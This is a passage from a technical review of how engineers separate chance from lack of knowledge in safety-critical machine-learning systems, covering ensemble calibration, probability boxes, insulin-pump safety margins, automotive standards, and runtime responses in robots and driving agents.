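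Of the 17 methods tested, most tracked the spread more closely than the full quantity, so they missed the model's bias. Two methods related to Gaussian processes came closest to the correct values. The data were tables of numbers with simulated outcomes, so the ranking may not hold for camera images. Still, the study supports the bias argument by comparing the estimates with a known correct answer instead of relying on a correlation.

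For safety-critical systems, Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking bias separately against held-out data or expert knowledge, and using several methods together. Both are sound. Their third recommendation is to treat an epistemic estimate as a lower bound on the uncertainty that more knowledge could remove, but the estimate can exceed that amount. In Young's analysis of starting values, an ensemble could disagree widely even when the true epistemic uncertainty was zero.

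### Calibrating the two parts together

Developers usually correct an overconfident classifier with one constant, called a temperature, that makes all its probabilities more or less extreme. If an ensemble exaggerates noise and understates its ignorance, no single constant can correct both. *JUCAL* uses two. The constant c₁ adjusts how extreme each member's prediction is, and c₂ stretches or shrinks the differences between members:

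new score of a member = [average score + c₂ × (member's score − average score)] / c₁

The scores are the numbers that a network converts into probabilities. With two labels, they can be log-odds, where 0 means a probability of 50 percent. The procedure tries many pairs of constants and keeps the pair that assigns the highest probability to the outcomes in a calibration set.

Suppose an ensemble's two members give log-odds of 2.0 and 2.2 for a familiar input, and 0.5 and 3.5 for an unfamiliar one. Setting c₁ to 1 and c₂ to 2 changes the first pair to 1.9 and 2.3 and the second to −1 and 5. The ensemble's average probability stays at 89 percent for the familiar input but falls from 80 to 63 percent for the unfamiliar one, whereas a temperature would have changed both.

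On 12 text classification data sets, six of them reduced versions of the others, the method raised the probability given to the correct label and shrank prediction sets by up to 20 percent. On most data sets, an ensemble of five models calibrated with the method beat an ensemble of 50 calibrated with temperature scaling, while needing about a tenth of the computation to run. The method also did well in a test that varied the amount of training data. When the data grew tenfold, the epistemic estimate of the ensemble of 50 fell on all six tasks, while the aleatory estimate showed no consistent trend.

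Joint calibration can only rescale existing disagreement between the members. If they all predict the same thing, their differences stay zero whatever the value of c₂. Joint calibration therefore cannot repair the collapse in Young's experiment or reveal a bias that every member shares. The constants also come from the calibration cases, so they may be wrong for conditions those cases do not include.

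### Asking whether the input belongs

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, argue that no way of dividing the prediction's uncertainty is enough, because both parts depend on the assumption that the input is valid. They show that the number of models limits how much the models can disagree. Disagreement among five models can't exceed log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, however strange the input is.

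One study trained five networks on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, and tested them on a mixture of images, one-fifth of which were photographs of house numbers. The epistemic estimate was not systematically higher for the house numbers. Rejecting the most uncertain images first worked worst with the epistemic estimate and better with the aleatory estimate. Engineers who use epistemic uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs expect the opposite.

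Their proposal is to model the joint distribution

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the usual prediction for the input x, and p(x) is how likely such an input is, judging by the training data. They call the uncertainty about whether x belongs to the training domain "domain uncertainty". In their experiment, multiplying by the true p(x) greatly improved the choice of which predictions to reject.

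Nobody knows the true p(x) in a running system. The paper acknowledges that estimating it for images is very hard, and cites findings that generative models sometimes assign a higher probability to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. It also acknowledges that multiplying p(x) by the label's probability hides the source of the uncertainty. An input with a probability of 0.10 and a 50/50 label has the same joint score, 0.05, as an input with a probability of 0.05 and a label that the model treats as certain. A car might need a better view in the first case and more caution about its own model in the second, so a designer who adopts the idea should keep the two factors separate. The estimate of p(x) then serves much the same purpose as a distance score.

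### Testing the score for its task

Mucsányi and colleagues found in their benchmark that the best method differed from task to task, and that a score built for one purpose often did better than the estimate recommended for that purpose on theoretical grounds. They advise developers to state the task precisely and choose a score for it, combining separate scores if they need to measure both aleatory and epistemic uncertainty.

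Toure and Stephens provide a medical example. An eye-screening system has to refer uncertain photographs to a doctor, and missing a serious disease is far worse than a false alarm. A single epistemic number does not show whether the doubt concerns a serious condition or two harmless ones. They therefore calculate a score for each label k:

Cₖ = variance of the predicted probabilities / (2 × their average)

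Dividing by the average keeps the score from shrinking to almost nothing for rare labels, whose probabilities are always small. In a test using a pool of nearly 40,000 photographs, using the score for the serious grades to decide which patients to refer reduced the risk of passing a serious case as harmless by 35 percent compared with using the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty.

Wizgall and colleagues agree that task performance is the right test when only the task matters. They object to using it as evidence that an epistemic estimate is correct, because a score can do well for other reasons, and even a perfect estimate may not solve the task. If the insulin pump's score only has to trigger the fallback, it can be judged by how often it does so before a dangerous prediction, in recordings that include real sensor gaps. If the makers also want to use the score to choose between collecting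 more records and fitting a better sensor, it has to pass the noise and data tests as well, since an estimate that counted ignorance as noise would lead them to fit a better sensor when they needed more records.

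## How to choose design measures before deployment

The makers of an insulin pump can respond to uncertainty by fitting a better sensor, collecting more records, widening a safety margin or forbidding some uses of the pump. Gansch and Adee sort such measures into four groups, adapted from a scheme by Jean-Claude Laprie and colleagues for dealing with faults in computer systems.

| Group | Purpose | Examples | Uncertainty it acts on |
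|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Keep uncertainty out of the system | Restricting where the system operates, simple designs, parts with well-known behaviour | Every kind, within the conditions excluded |
| Removal | Supply missing knowledge | Targeted data, experiments, field monitoring | Epistemic, including gaps that nobody has noticed yet |
| Tolerance | Keep the system safe despite uncertainty | Margins, different types of sensor, components that report their own uncertainty | Aleatory, and epistemic if the designer can bound it |
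| Forecasting | Estimate how much uncertainty remains | Risk calculations, tests before release | Every kind that the calculation or test covers, without reducing aleatory uncertainty |

Gansch and Adee advise designers to consider prevention first, because uncertainty that never enters the system needs no further measures. They expect that prevention and removal won't be enough for self-driving cars, which also need tolerance because they meet unforeseen situations on open roads. Their advice doesn't account for cost, and a wider margin is sometimes cheaper than a restriction.

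### Prevention

Designers can reduce errors by restricting a system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it may operate. Suppose a self-driving shuttle makes one dangerous error per 1,000 hours in clear weather and 20 per 1,000 hours in fog, and 5 percent of hours are foggy. In 1,000 hours of service, it makes an average of 0.95 dangerous errors in clear weather and 1 in fog. Keeping it in the depot during fog cuts the total from 1.95 to 0.95 and reduces service hours by 5 percent. The designer does not need to know whether the errors in fog come from blurred images or from a lack of foggy training data, because the restriction removes both. Restrictions are therefore useful when nobody trusts the separate estimates of aleatory and epistemic uncertainty.

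A restriction works only if someone or something can tell when it applies. If the shuttle fails to recognise a tenth of the foggy hours, the errors rise from 0.95 to 1.05. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) describes a way to enforce restrictions in a car that recognises road signs. Software checks each camera image before the learned component receives it and may reject images that are too dark, too noisy or damaged by dead pixels. A rejection can put the car into a safe state, but the checks cover only the problems their designers listed.

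Uncertainty is easier to prevent inside the system than in its surroundings. In Pinto's example, messages between a sensor and a controller have a variable delay over WiFi, which engineers have to model statistically, but a time-triggered network guarantees an upper limit on the delay. The surroundings of an autonomous system are hard to bound at design time. Pinto also notes that reducing uncertainty usually makes a design more complex and expensive, which conflicts with Gansch and Adee's advice to keep architectures simple.

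### Removal

Removal starts with finding the gap in knowledge that matters most. Gansch and Adee illustrate this with a camera that recognises cars and pedestrians. In their invented figures, 60 percent of the objects in its view are cars, 30 percent are pedestrians and 10 percent are something else. When a pedestrian is present, the camera reports a pedestrian with probability 0.9, a car with probability 0.005 and nothing with probability 0.045. Gansch and Adee assign the remaining 0.05 to "car or pedestrian", because the developers do not know how to split it between the two. The recognition rate for pedestrians is therefore between 90 and 95 percent, and more test images would narrow that range.

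The same figures show a larger problem with objects that are neither cars nor pedestrians. The camera reports nothing for 70 percent of them, which is 7 percent of all objects. (The probabilities for these objects add up to only 0.9, so the true share could be a little higher.) It also reports nothing for 4.5 percent of cars and pedestrians, which is about 4 percent of all objects. More images of pedestrians would not help the camera detect the other objects. The developers have to find out what else is on the road and extend the model to include it.

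Hawkins gives a more detailed example of targeted data collection, for a sign recogniser that has to work in four conditions each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, sign obstruction and sign damage. These make 1,728 combinations, and Hawkins requires samples of every viable one. The data set has about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign. One image of every type in every combination would take about 74,000 images, so even if many combinations cannot occur, real photographs would cover the rest thinly.

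The developers in the example find too few images with heavy rain, so they add artificial ones, using simple formulas for fog and generative AI for glare and rain. Artificial rain helps the recogniser learn what is already known about rain, but it cannot reveal an unexpected effect of real rain on this camera. That part of the uncertainty is mechanism-reducible, and reducing it requires photographs taken in the rain. The original images come from Germany, whereas the car will drive in Britain, so the developers remove signs that do not exist on British roads. The images were also taken with a different camera, which the developers accept because its performance and resolution are comparable.

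Hawkins also requires equal numbers of images for every type of sign, so that the recogniser learns rare signs properly, but this distorts the uncertainty estimates. If a blurred image fits two signs equally well and one is 50 times as common on the road, a model trained on equal numbers gives each sign a probability of 50 percent, when the correct probabilities are 98 and 2 percent. Developers who balance their training data therefore have to correct the probabilities afterwards. Hawkins advises against balancing the verification data.

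Some gaps appear only after release, so Gansch and Adee also count field monitoring as uncertainty removal. Designers have to plan it before deployment because a product can send back only the data it was built to record. If a common medicine makes a glucose sensor read too high, an insulin pump that uploads only its own readings and doses will not expose the error, but one that also prompts the user for an occasional blood test could.

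### Tolerance and the size of a margin

Redundancy and safety margins are the usual ways to tolerate uncertainty. Redundant units protect best when they have different weaknesses, since units that share an unknown defect tend to fail together. Gansch and Adee therefore recommend redundant designs with "diverse uncertainties", such as different sensors with overlapping fields of view. A different type of sensor can also reduce aleatory uncertainty by measuring something the first sensor does not.

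A margin can protect against both kinds of uncertainty, but each adds to the required margin in a different way. Suppose an insulin pump predicts a glucose level of 90 mg/dL, levels below 70 are dangerous, and the prediction has random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10. The danger threshold is two standard deviations below the prediction, so the chance that the actual level is dangerous is about 2.3 percent.

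Now suppose the sensor also has a constant bias of unknown size, up to 8 mg/dL in either direction. If the bias makes the prediction 8 mg/dL too high, the true centre is 82 and the risk is 11.5 percent. If the prediction is 8 mg/dL too low, the centre is 98 and the risk is 0.3 percent. The designer knows only that the risk is between these two values.

The designer wants a risk of at most 1 percent even with the worst bias. In a bell curve, 1 percent of outcomes lie more than 2.33 standard deviations below the centre, so the prediction has to exceed 70 by

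margin = 2.33 × standard deviation of the noise + largest bias

which is 23.3 + 8, or about 31 mg/dL.

| Design | Margin (mg/dL) | Lowest prediction at which the pump doses normally |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of 10, no bias | 23 | 93 |
| Noise of 10, bias up to 8 | 31 | 101 |
| Noise of 5, bias up to 8 | 20 | 90 |
| Noise of 10, bias up to 4 | 27 | 97 |

Halving the noise reduces the margin by almost 12 mg/dL, while halving the range of the bias reduces it by 4. A designer who always worked on epistemic uncertainty first, on the grounds that it is the reducible kind, would choose the less effective measure here. Different numbers can reverse the result. With noise of 4 and a bias of up to 20, the margin is about 29, and halving the range of the bias reduces it by 10, while halving the noise reduces it by less than 5. Cost also matters, because a few blood tests may be much cheaper than a sensor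 with half the noise.

The designer could instead treat every bias between −8 and 8 as equally likely and require an average risk of 1 percent across wearers. The margin then falls to about 26. But a bias lasts as long as the sensor does, so a wearer whose sensor had the worst bias would run a risk of about 4 percent every time the prediction was at the limit. The larger margin of 31 keeps the risk to about 1 percent even for that wearer.

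### Probability boxes

The range of 0.3 to 11.5 percent applies to a single limit, 70 mg/dL. The same calculation gives a lowest and a highest probability for any other glucose level:

| Event | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose below 70 | 0.3% | 11.5% |
| Glucose below 80 | 4% | 42% |
| Glucose below 90 | 21% | 79% |
| Glucose below 100 | 58% | 96% |

On a graph, each column becomes a rising curve, and the area between the two curves is a probability box, or p-box. *Structural reliability analysis for p-boxes using multi-level meta-models* (2017) explains that a single curve would assume the analyst knows the probabilities exactly, which sparse data rarely justify. In the pump's p-box, noise determines the slope of the curves, and the unknown bias determines the distance between them. Less noise makes the curves steeper, while a smaller range of bias brings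 them closer together.

A parametric p-box assumes a family of distributions, here bell curves with a standard deviation of 10 and a centre between 82 and 98. A free p-box allows any distribution between the two boundary curves. Both give the same range for the probability that glucose is below 70, but their ranges for other probabilities can differ greatly. For glucose between 80 and 90, the range is 18 to 38 percent in the parametric box and 0 to 75 percent in the free one. The free box is safer if nobody knows the shape of the errors, but it includes physically implausible distributions.

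### Simulation with two loops

The pump example is simple enough to solve with a formula. For a model of a whole pump or car, engineers usually run simulations, and they need two nested loops, as in the reactor weld study, to keep the two kinds of uncertainty separate. In the pump example, the outer loop picks a bias between −8 and 8, and the inner loop draws, say, 10,000 random errors with that bias and counts how often glucose falls below 70.

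With 100 values of the bias, the simulation produces 100 risks between 0.3 and 11.5 percent. If the program instead drew a new bias with each random error, it would report a single risk of about 3.5 percent. That average is correct, but it doesn't show that some sensors put their wearers at much higher risk.

Separating the loops takes a lot of computation. With 10,000 draws, the estimate of a 1 percent risk has a typical error of about a tenth of its value, and repeating those draws for 100 outer values takes a million runs. Finding the worst case can take even more. A designer can try both ends of the range when there is one unknown, but with ten unknowns, only one random outer draw in ten billion would have all of them in the worst tenth of their ranges, so analysts use a search algorithm instead of random draws.

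### Choosing among the methods

*Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, a 2026 guide in the journal *Structural Safety*, compares three methods and recommends choosing a method based on the available information and the decision to be made.

P-boxes are suitable when the designer can justify only upper and lower limits for the unknown quantities. They are enough if the decision depends only on the worst case. The guide warns that designing a new structure for the worst case alone can be too conservative.

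**Fuzzy probability** repeats the p-box calculation for narrower and narrower ranges. For the pump, a bias of up to 8 gives a risk of 0.3 to 11.5 percent, a bias of up to 4 gives 0.8 to 5.5 percent, and no bias gives 2.3 percent. The worst-case risk falls quickly as the range narrows, so calibration is worth considering. If that risk hardly changed, a designer who cared only about the worst case would gain little from more data.

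**Hierarchical models** assign probabilities to the unknown quantities as well. If every bias between −8 and 8 is equally likely, 28 percent of sensors have a risk above 5 percent. This method needs enough data or expert knowledge to justify the probabilities, but it is the only one of the three with a built-in way to update the probabilities from new measurements.

The guide applies all three to the structure described earlier, which has an average strength of 50, an average load of 20 and a failure probability of 0.27 percent. If the averages can be wrong by 10 percent and the standard deviations by 10 to 25 percent, the failure probability could be anywhere from 0.005 to 2.8 percent. A free p-box widens this range only slightly, to 0.004–3.0 percent.

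The hierarchical version starts with broader uncertainty and then adds five measurements each of strength and load. The measured strengths average 43.6 and the loads 31, both worse than expected. The guide's 95 percent interval for the failure probability ran from almost 0 to 16 percent before the measurements and from 0.4 to 24 percent afterwards. The guide calls the new interval narrower, but it is wider in percentage points, and only the ratio between its ends fell. The standard deviation of the failure probability, relative to its mean, did fall by 63 percent. New data can therefore reduce relative uncertainty and still show that a design is more dangerous than expected, so a designer should not count on data collection to justify a smaller margin.

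For critical decisions, the guide advises trying several methods and checking whether they lead to the same choice. Its examples cover only uncertainty about the probability distributions of the inputs. In a learning-enabled system, the model that connects inputs to outcomes may also be wrong, for instance during exercise. None of the three methods will include that error unless the designer adds it.

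### Chance-constrained, robust and adaptive control

A controller can apply margins automatically, and the main approaches differ in what they assume about uncertainty. Chance-constrained control limits the probability of breaking a safety rule, for example to 1 percent. It requires a probability distribution, so it suits aleatory uncertainty with well-known statistics. Robust control keeps the system within its limits for every disturbance inside a stated range. It needs no probabilities and handles noise and ignorance the same way, but its guarantee does not hold outside that range. Adaptive control estimates an unknown quantity during operation and adjusts to it, so it suits epistemic uncertainty about quantities that stay constant or change slowly.

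| Approach | What the designer has to know | Margin for the pump (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance-constrained, ignoring bias | The distribution of the noise | 23 |
| Chance-constrained for the worst bias | The distribution of the noise and the range of the bias | 31 |
| Robust | Limits for both, here 30 for noise and 8 for bias | 38 |
| Adaptive, with a chance constraint | As in the second row, plus a way to measure the bias | 31 at first, 27 once the range of the bias has halved |

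These approaches are easy to misuse. A chance constraint that ignores bias underestimates the risk. In the pump example, a margin of 23 is meant to keep the risk at 1 percent, but with the worst bias the risk is 6 percent. A robust controller protects only against errors within its assumed limits. Bell-shaped noise has no limits, so the figure of 30 in the table will occasionally be too small. An adaptive controller can learn only from informative data. If its only input is the biased sensor, it cannot detect the bias, and there is no basis for reducing the margin.

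In their survey, Khan and colleagues similarly match methods to types of uncertainty. They give chance-constrained control, a method for planning safe motion, as an example under aleatory uncertainty. They link robust and adaptive control to uncertain physical behaviour and disturbances, a category that mixes aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. They list both among the main strategies in the literature, along with monitoring during operation and probabilistic reasoning.

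### Forecasting from tests without failures

Before release, somebody has to judge whether the remaining risk is low enough. Suppose a component passes n independent tests. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, or 1 percent after 300 tests without failure. A single failure in n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

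The tests reduce epistemic uncertainty about the failure rate, but they do not show when the next failure will happen or make the component safer.

The rule makes very low failure rates impractical to prove by testing alone. Pinto gives the probability of losing control of a commercial aircraft as one in a billion per flight hour. Demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. If developers retrain a learned component, they have to restart the count of failure-free hours unless they can show that the old tests still apply to the new version.

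Independence is often the weakest assumption. A test drive may produce thousands of images, but successive images are nearly identical. If 10,000 correctly classified images come from 20 drives, and each drive tends to go entirely well or entirely badly, the tests are closer to 20 trials than to 10,000. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 14 percent of drives instead of 0.03 percent of images.

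The bound also holds only for the conditions tested. Suppose a pump makes 1,000 predictions without a dangerous error while its wearers are at rest, so the bound at rest is 0.3 percent. If wearers exercise 10 percent of the time and nobody has tested the pump during exercise, every prediction during exercise could be wrong, and the overall bound is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 100, or about 10 percent. Adding 300 successful tests during exercise would reduce it to about 0.4 percent, whereas adding them at rest would hardly change it. The 0.4 percent figure comes with slightly less confidence because the bounds for rest and exercise both have to hold.

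Developers can also search for the point at which a model fails. In the example from Hawkins, they added artificial haze to images until the sign recogniser no longer met its target. The chosen model met the target up to a haze level of 0.5 on the test's scale. A designer could use this limit to decide how much fog the car may drive in, if someone has related the artificial haze to real visibility.

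### What the standards for cars require

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also known as ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but a system's specification or performance is insufficient. It divides driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. For known hazards, its measures include changing the system, restricting its functions and handing control to the driver. For unknown hazardous scenarios, labelled "Area 3" in a draft (ISO, 2021), developers evaluate the remaining risk and document the validation results. They also set criteria for acceptable risk before release and keep observing the system afterwards.

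Designers cannot list unknown scenarios, but they can estimate how often those scenarios cause harm. If a car drives three million kilometres on a representative sample of roads without a hazardous event, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about one hazardous event per million kilometres for all scenarios together, including those nobody has thought of. The estimate does not identify the scenarios, and it no longer holds if the roads or traffic change.

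ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends this approach to learned components. According to Hawkins, it requires developers to analyse data sets for shortcomings that could violate a safety requirement, find their causes, and specify countermeasures. They must trace every data requirement to a safety requirement and account for shortcomings that appear after deployment. They must also report any part of the input range in which the component does not meet its safety requirements, so that the designers of the rest of the car can compensate.

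Neither ISO 21448 nor ISO/PAS 8800 is organized around the distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. The terms do not appear in the scope or headings of ISO 21448, or in the introduction or headings of ISO/PAS 8800, although ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on deriving safety requirements "to manage uncertainty". In Gansch and Adee's terms, unknown hazardous scenarios are largely an epistemic or ontological problem, and dealing with shortcomings in data is a form of removal. The standards thus address many of the same problems under other names, and a developer can apparently follow them without estimating the two kinds separately.

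More specific guidance is in preparation. BSI's *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*, a proposal for an international standard, lists related AI standards and says that they do not treat uncertainty quantification in detail. A document on the same subject from DIN, the German standards institute, explains aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in an informative annex, which contains no requirements. ISO's *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) is under review.

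*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* also criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component. The paper argues that nobody has done this for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself under certain conditions and the driver has to take over on request.

Distinguishing chance from ignorance can help designers translate a safety limit for the whole car into a requirement for one component. Hawkins starts with a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles and derives a requirement that the component detect stop signs correctly in 95 percent of images within 80 metres. Suppose each sign appears in 20 images. If every image has an independent 5 percent chance of a miss, the component will almost never miss a sign in all 20. But if the training data lacked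 one design of sign, and that design makes up 5 percent of the signs on the road, the component could miss one sign in 20 in every image and still meet the requirement. A designer can address this by also limiting the share of signs that the component misses in every image.

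## How to respond during operation

Designers set requirements and safety margins before deploying a system. Once it is running, the system must handle each doubtful reading or prediction within minutes or fractions of a second, so it can't wait for thousands of new training examples.

### Five steps

1. Detect: compare inputs, predictions and outcomes with those of normal operation, and raise an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold.
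2. Attribute: look for the cause, with a quick test if there is time.
3. Respond: choose the action that suits the cause, or a cautious one if the cause is unclear.
4. Recover: return to normal operation once there is evidence that the cause has gone.
5. Record: store what happened, so that developers can use it for retraining.

Suppose an insulin pump predicted that the wearer's glucose would now be 150 mg/dL, but its sensor reads 100. If the next reading, five minutes later, is 148, the 100 was probably noise and the pump's filter can deal with it. If it is 98, noise is an unlikely explanation. Either the prediction was wrong, perhaps because the wearer has been exercising, or the sensor has developed a bias. A blood test would distinguish between the two, and the pump should use its fallback until the wearer has done one.

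The cause of the uncertainty also determines when the system should return to normal operation, as with the shuttle that misread a signal. The pump can return to normal as soon as a burst of noise settles, but if its model lacks information about exercise, an hour without trouble is weak evidence that the problem has gone.

If the fallback prevents a dangerous low, it can hide whether the original prediction was wrong. The pump should therefore also record the dose it would have given, the prediction behind that dose, and any alarms that turned out to be false.

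### Matching the response to the cause

| Cause | Suitable response | A wrong response and its cost |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy readings | Filter them or measure again | Weaker movements leave the readings as bad as before and reduce control |
| Changed physical behaviour, such as a heavier load | Gentler commands, a test movement, a new estimate of the load | Heavier filtering delays the evidence that something has changed |
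| An unfamiliar object or place | Slow down, look from another angle, ask someone who knows more, or fall back | Repeating the same measurement gives the same wrong answer with more apparent support |
| Chance that nobody can predict | Keep a margin | Handing over to someone who knows no more costs time and gains nothing |

A wrong match can leave the pump's filter far behind a real change in glucose. Suppose glucose drops suddenly by 40 mg/dL and then stays level. If the filter gives each reading its usual weight of 0.39, its estimate falls by 31 mg/dL within three readings. If the pump wrongly treats the drop as noise and cuts the weight to 0.1, the estimate falls by only 11 mg/dL.

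### A robot arm with two alarms

In *TRIAGE*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) used a simulator to measure the harm from wrong matches. A seven-joint robot arm had to grip a cube and lift it to a target height. A trained network controlled the arm using 36 numbers, including the joints' positions and speeds and the cube's position. The researchers left the network unchanged and added two alarms, each with its own response.

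The noise alarm uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an observation lies from the average of normal observations, relative to how much those observations vary. For a single number with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 2, a reading of 56 has a distance of 3. The alarm goes off when the distance is larger than that of 95 percent of normal observations. The system then takes five new readings and averages them, which cuts the noise variance to a fifth.

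The other alarm is meant to detect changes in physical behaviour. Five small networks predict how the observation will change after each command, and the alarm goes off when their average prediction differs too much from the actual change. Kumar and colleagues trained these networks on noisy inputs paired with the correct changes, so that sensor noise alone would rarely set off the alarm. When the alarm goes off, the system reduces the next command by 30 percent.

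They then added sensor noise, doubled the cube's mass, or did both. Each method had 1,000 attempts in each condition. These are the percentages of successful lifts:

| Method | Normal | Sensor noise | Doubled mass | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No response | 100.0 | 63.8 | 72.4 | 44.6 |
| Average new readings at every step | 97.4 | 89.2 | 64.8 | 57.3 |
| Weaken every command | 88.6 | 58.4 | 78.3 | 50.2 |
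| Either alarm triggers both responses | 96.8 | 80.6 | 70.1 | 59.4 |
| Each alarm triggers its own response | 99.6 | 94.2 | 84.2 | 80.4 |

Each response helped with its own problem but did harm with the other. With both disturbances present, matching responses to alarms raised success from 59.4 to 80.4 percent. With doubled mass alone, the combined rule did worse than no response, at 70.1 against 72.4 percent. Chance typically produces a difference of about 2 percentage points between two methods with 1,000 attempts each, so this result would not be convincing by itself. But the combined rule also did worse than no response in three other tests with a changed mass or friction, and the gaps ranged from 2.3 to 3.4 points.

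The alarm rates help explain the results. Under sensor noise, the noise alarm went off in 85.2 percent of time steps and the second alarm in 1.8 percent. The combined rule therefore needlessly weakened the arm's movements most of the time. Under doubled mass, the second alarm went off in only 12.4 percent of steps, because the cube's mass makes no difference until the arm grips it.

Response strength mattered much less when each alarm triggered its own response. When both disturbances were present, raising the reduction in commands from 15 to 50 percent lowered the combined rule's success rate from 63.2 to 54.8 percent, while the success rate with separate responses stayed between 79.1 and 80.4 percent.

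### What the experiment supports

The noise remedy is impossible on a real robot because it relies on the simulator's exact record of the arm and cube. The program got five new readings by adding fresh noise to that record five times. A real robot takes its readings one after another while it moves, so averaging them mixes different positions, and filtering them adds delay. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy is idealized and suggest a Kalman filter or a learned noise remover for physical systems. The 94.2 percent under sensor noise is therefore best read as optimistic.

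The harm from the wrong match also depends on this remedy. When the sensors were already accurate, the procedure replaced a good reading with an average of five noisy ones, which probably explains why averaging at every step reduced success under doubled mass. A real filter would cause a different kind of harm, which could be larger or smaller. It is unclear why, under sensor noise, averaging at every step did worse than averaging only after an alarm (89.2 against 94.2 percent), even though every reading was noisy.

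Kumar and colleagues call the first score aleatoric and the second epistemic, but both names are questionable. Other researchers use the Mahalanobis distance as an epistemic score, and in the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues it did not correlate with human disagreement about labels. If someone put the cube in an unusual place, the distance would rise even with perfect sensors, and new readings would not help.

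The second score is a prediction error, so the robot can calculate it only after moving. It does not measure how uncertain the five networks were beforehand, and a chance event such as a slip would also raise it. Doubling the cube's mass does create epistemic uncertainty, because the mass is unknown but has a definite value. But an alarm that goes off only after a wrong movement is of little use when that movement could injure someone.

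The experiment is good evidence that a robot should respond differently to bad readings and to changed physical behaviour. It provides much less evidence about the usual methods of dividing a prediction's uncertainty, because Kumar and colleagues did not use them. The two estimates from those methods tend to rise and fall together, so alarms based on them would often go off at the same time, and the separate rule would then behave much like the combined one.

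Kumar and colleagues also applied their scores to software that tracks pedestrians in video. A controller chose among five detection networks of different sizes and switched to a larger one when the epistemic score rose, but not when only the aleatoric score did. It used 58.2 percent less computation than always running the largest network, with almost the same accuracy. A controller with one combined score used only 44.6 percent less, because it also switched to larger networks for blurred images. The reported correlation of only 0.048 between the two scores comes from these videos, not from the robot arm.

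### Robots that follow instructions

Many newer robots use vision-language-action models. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues, 2026) describes these as models that turn images and instructions in ordinary language directly into movements, and lists measuring uncertainty among the field's open challenges. Like other inputs, an instruction can be unfamiliar, and it can also fail to match the camera image.

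Keller and colleagues calculated separate distance scores for each input. These scores detected reworded instructions, but stayed at chance level when the robot received a familiar instruction in a familiar scene that lacked the objects mentioned. Scores from the network's later layers, which combine the inputs, detected this mismatch.

An error in the robot's reported position had the opposite result. The position score alone clearly detected a false shift of 3 centimetres, while the two scores for the whole network missed it or detected it only weakly. A robot therefore needs both types of score. The separate scores could help choose a response, such as cleaning one camera or asking the user to rephrase, but Keller and colleagues have not tested such responses.

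They did test handing the task to a stronger network, trained on the same demonstrations plus altered versions of them. Both networks succeeded in 79 percent of attempts under normal conditions, but the stronger one coped much better with some changes:

| Change | Original network | Stronger network |
|---|---|---|
| Camera on the wrist blacked out | 0% | 50% |
| Instruction strongly reworded | 13% | 58% |
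| Names of objects replaced with synonyms | 27% | 68% |
| Average over all the changes tested | 58% | 71% |

Handing over does not always help. Image noise did not harm the original network, moving the camera hurt both networks about equally, and the stronger network did 9 percentage points worse when something partly hid the target. The robot therefore needs information about its helper's strengths as well as its own weaknesses. As Keller and colleagues note, if the same randomness affects both, handing over brings no expected gain. This is a good reason to reserve handovers for epistemic uncertainty that the helper does not share.

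Their scores also helped with the last of the five steps, choosing what to record for retraining. After 75 requests for demonstrations, the network succeeded in 65.7 percent of attempts when one of the scores guided the requests, compared with 54.7 percent when the requests were random. Part of the advantage may come from avoiding repeats, since all 75 demonstrations chosen with the score were new, compared with an average of 46 with random requests.

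All these tests took place in simulation, and every handover happened before the robot started its task. The tests do not show whether a score gives enough warning during a movement, how often it raises a false alarm, or whether a person could take over in time.

### Exploring and staying safe

A robot that always falls back when its epistemic uncertainty is high never learns about the situations it avoids. Suppose a warehouse robot has a grip that drops 10 percent of parcels, and a new grip is equally likely to drop 2 percent or 20 percent. The new grip's average is 11 percent, so a robot that considers only the next parcel will never use it. Over 10,000 parcels, the old grip drops 1,000. If the robot instead tries the new grip on 100 parcels and then keeps the better grip, it drops 200 if the new grip is good and 1,010 if it is bad, an average of 605.

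If the new grip were known to drop exactly 11 percent of boxes, there would be no reason to try it, because a test is useful only if its result could change a decision. The failures that exploration might cause also have to be tolerable. A hundred trials are reasonable with boxes of socks, but with something that could injure a person, the robot should do them in a simulator or under supervision.

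Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, studied a compromise in which a learning program can request help. The program was trained with rewards to cross simulated junctions without traffic lights. Its network had several output branches, each trained on different parts of its experience, which predicted a range of future rewards. The researchers estimated epistemic uncertainty from how much the branches' predictions of bad outcomes differed, and aleatory uncertainty from the spread of the predicted bad outcomes for the chosen action.

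When either estimate was high relative to its recent values, an expert took control of the car's speed. In the best version, the expert kept control for five steps, and the learner then acted without advice for at least five. The expert was a rule-based program with access to the position of every vehicle, including hidden ones. It was available only during training, for at most a set share of the steps.

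| Training | Success in fairly dense traffic | Success in the densest traffic |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 67.0% | 55.3% |
| Advice for one step at a time, up to 50% of training | 67.3% | 52.7% |
| Advice for five steps at a time, up to 25% | 69.4% | 57.7% |
| Advice for five steps at a time, up to 50% | 73.5% | 60.7% |
| Advice for five steps at a time, up to 75% | 64.2% | 47.1% |

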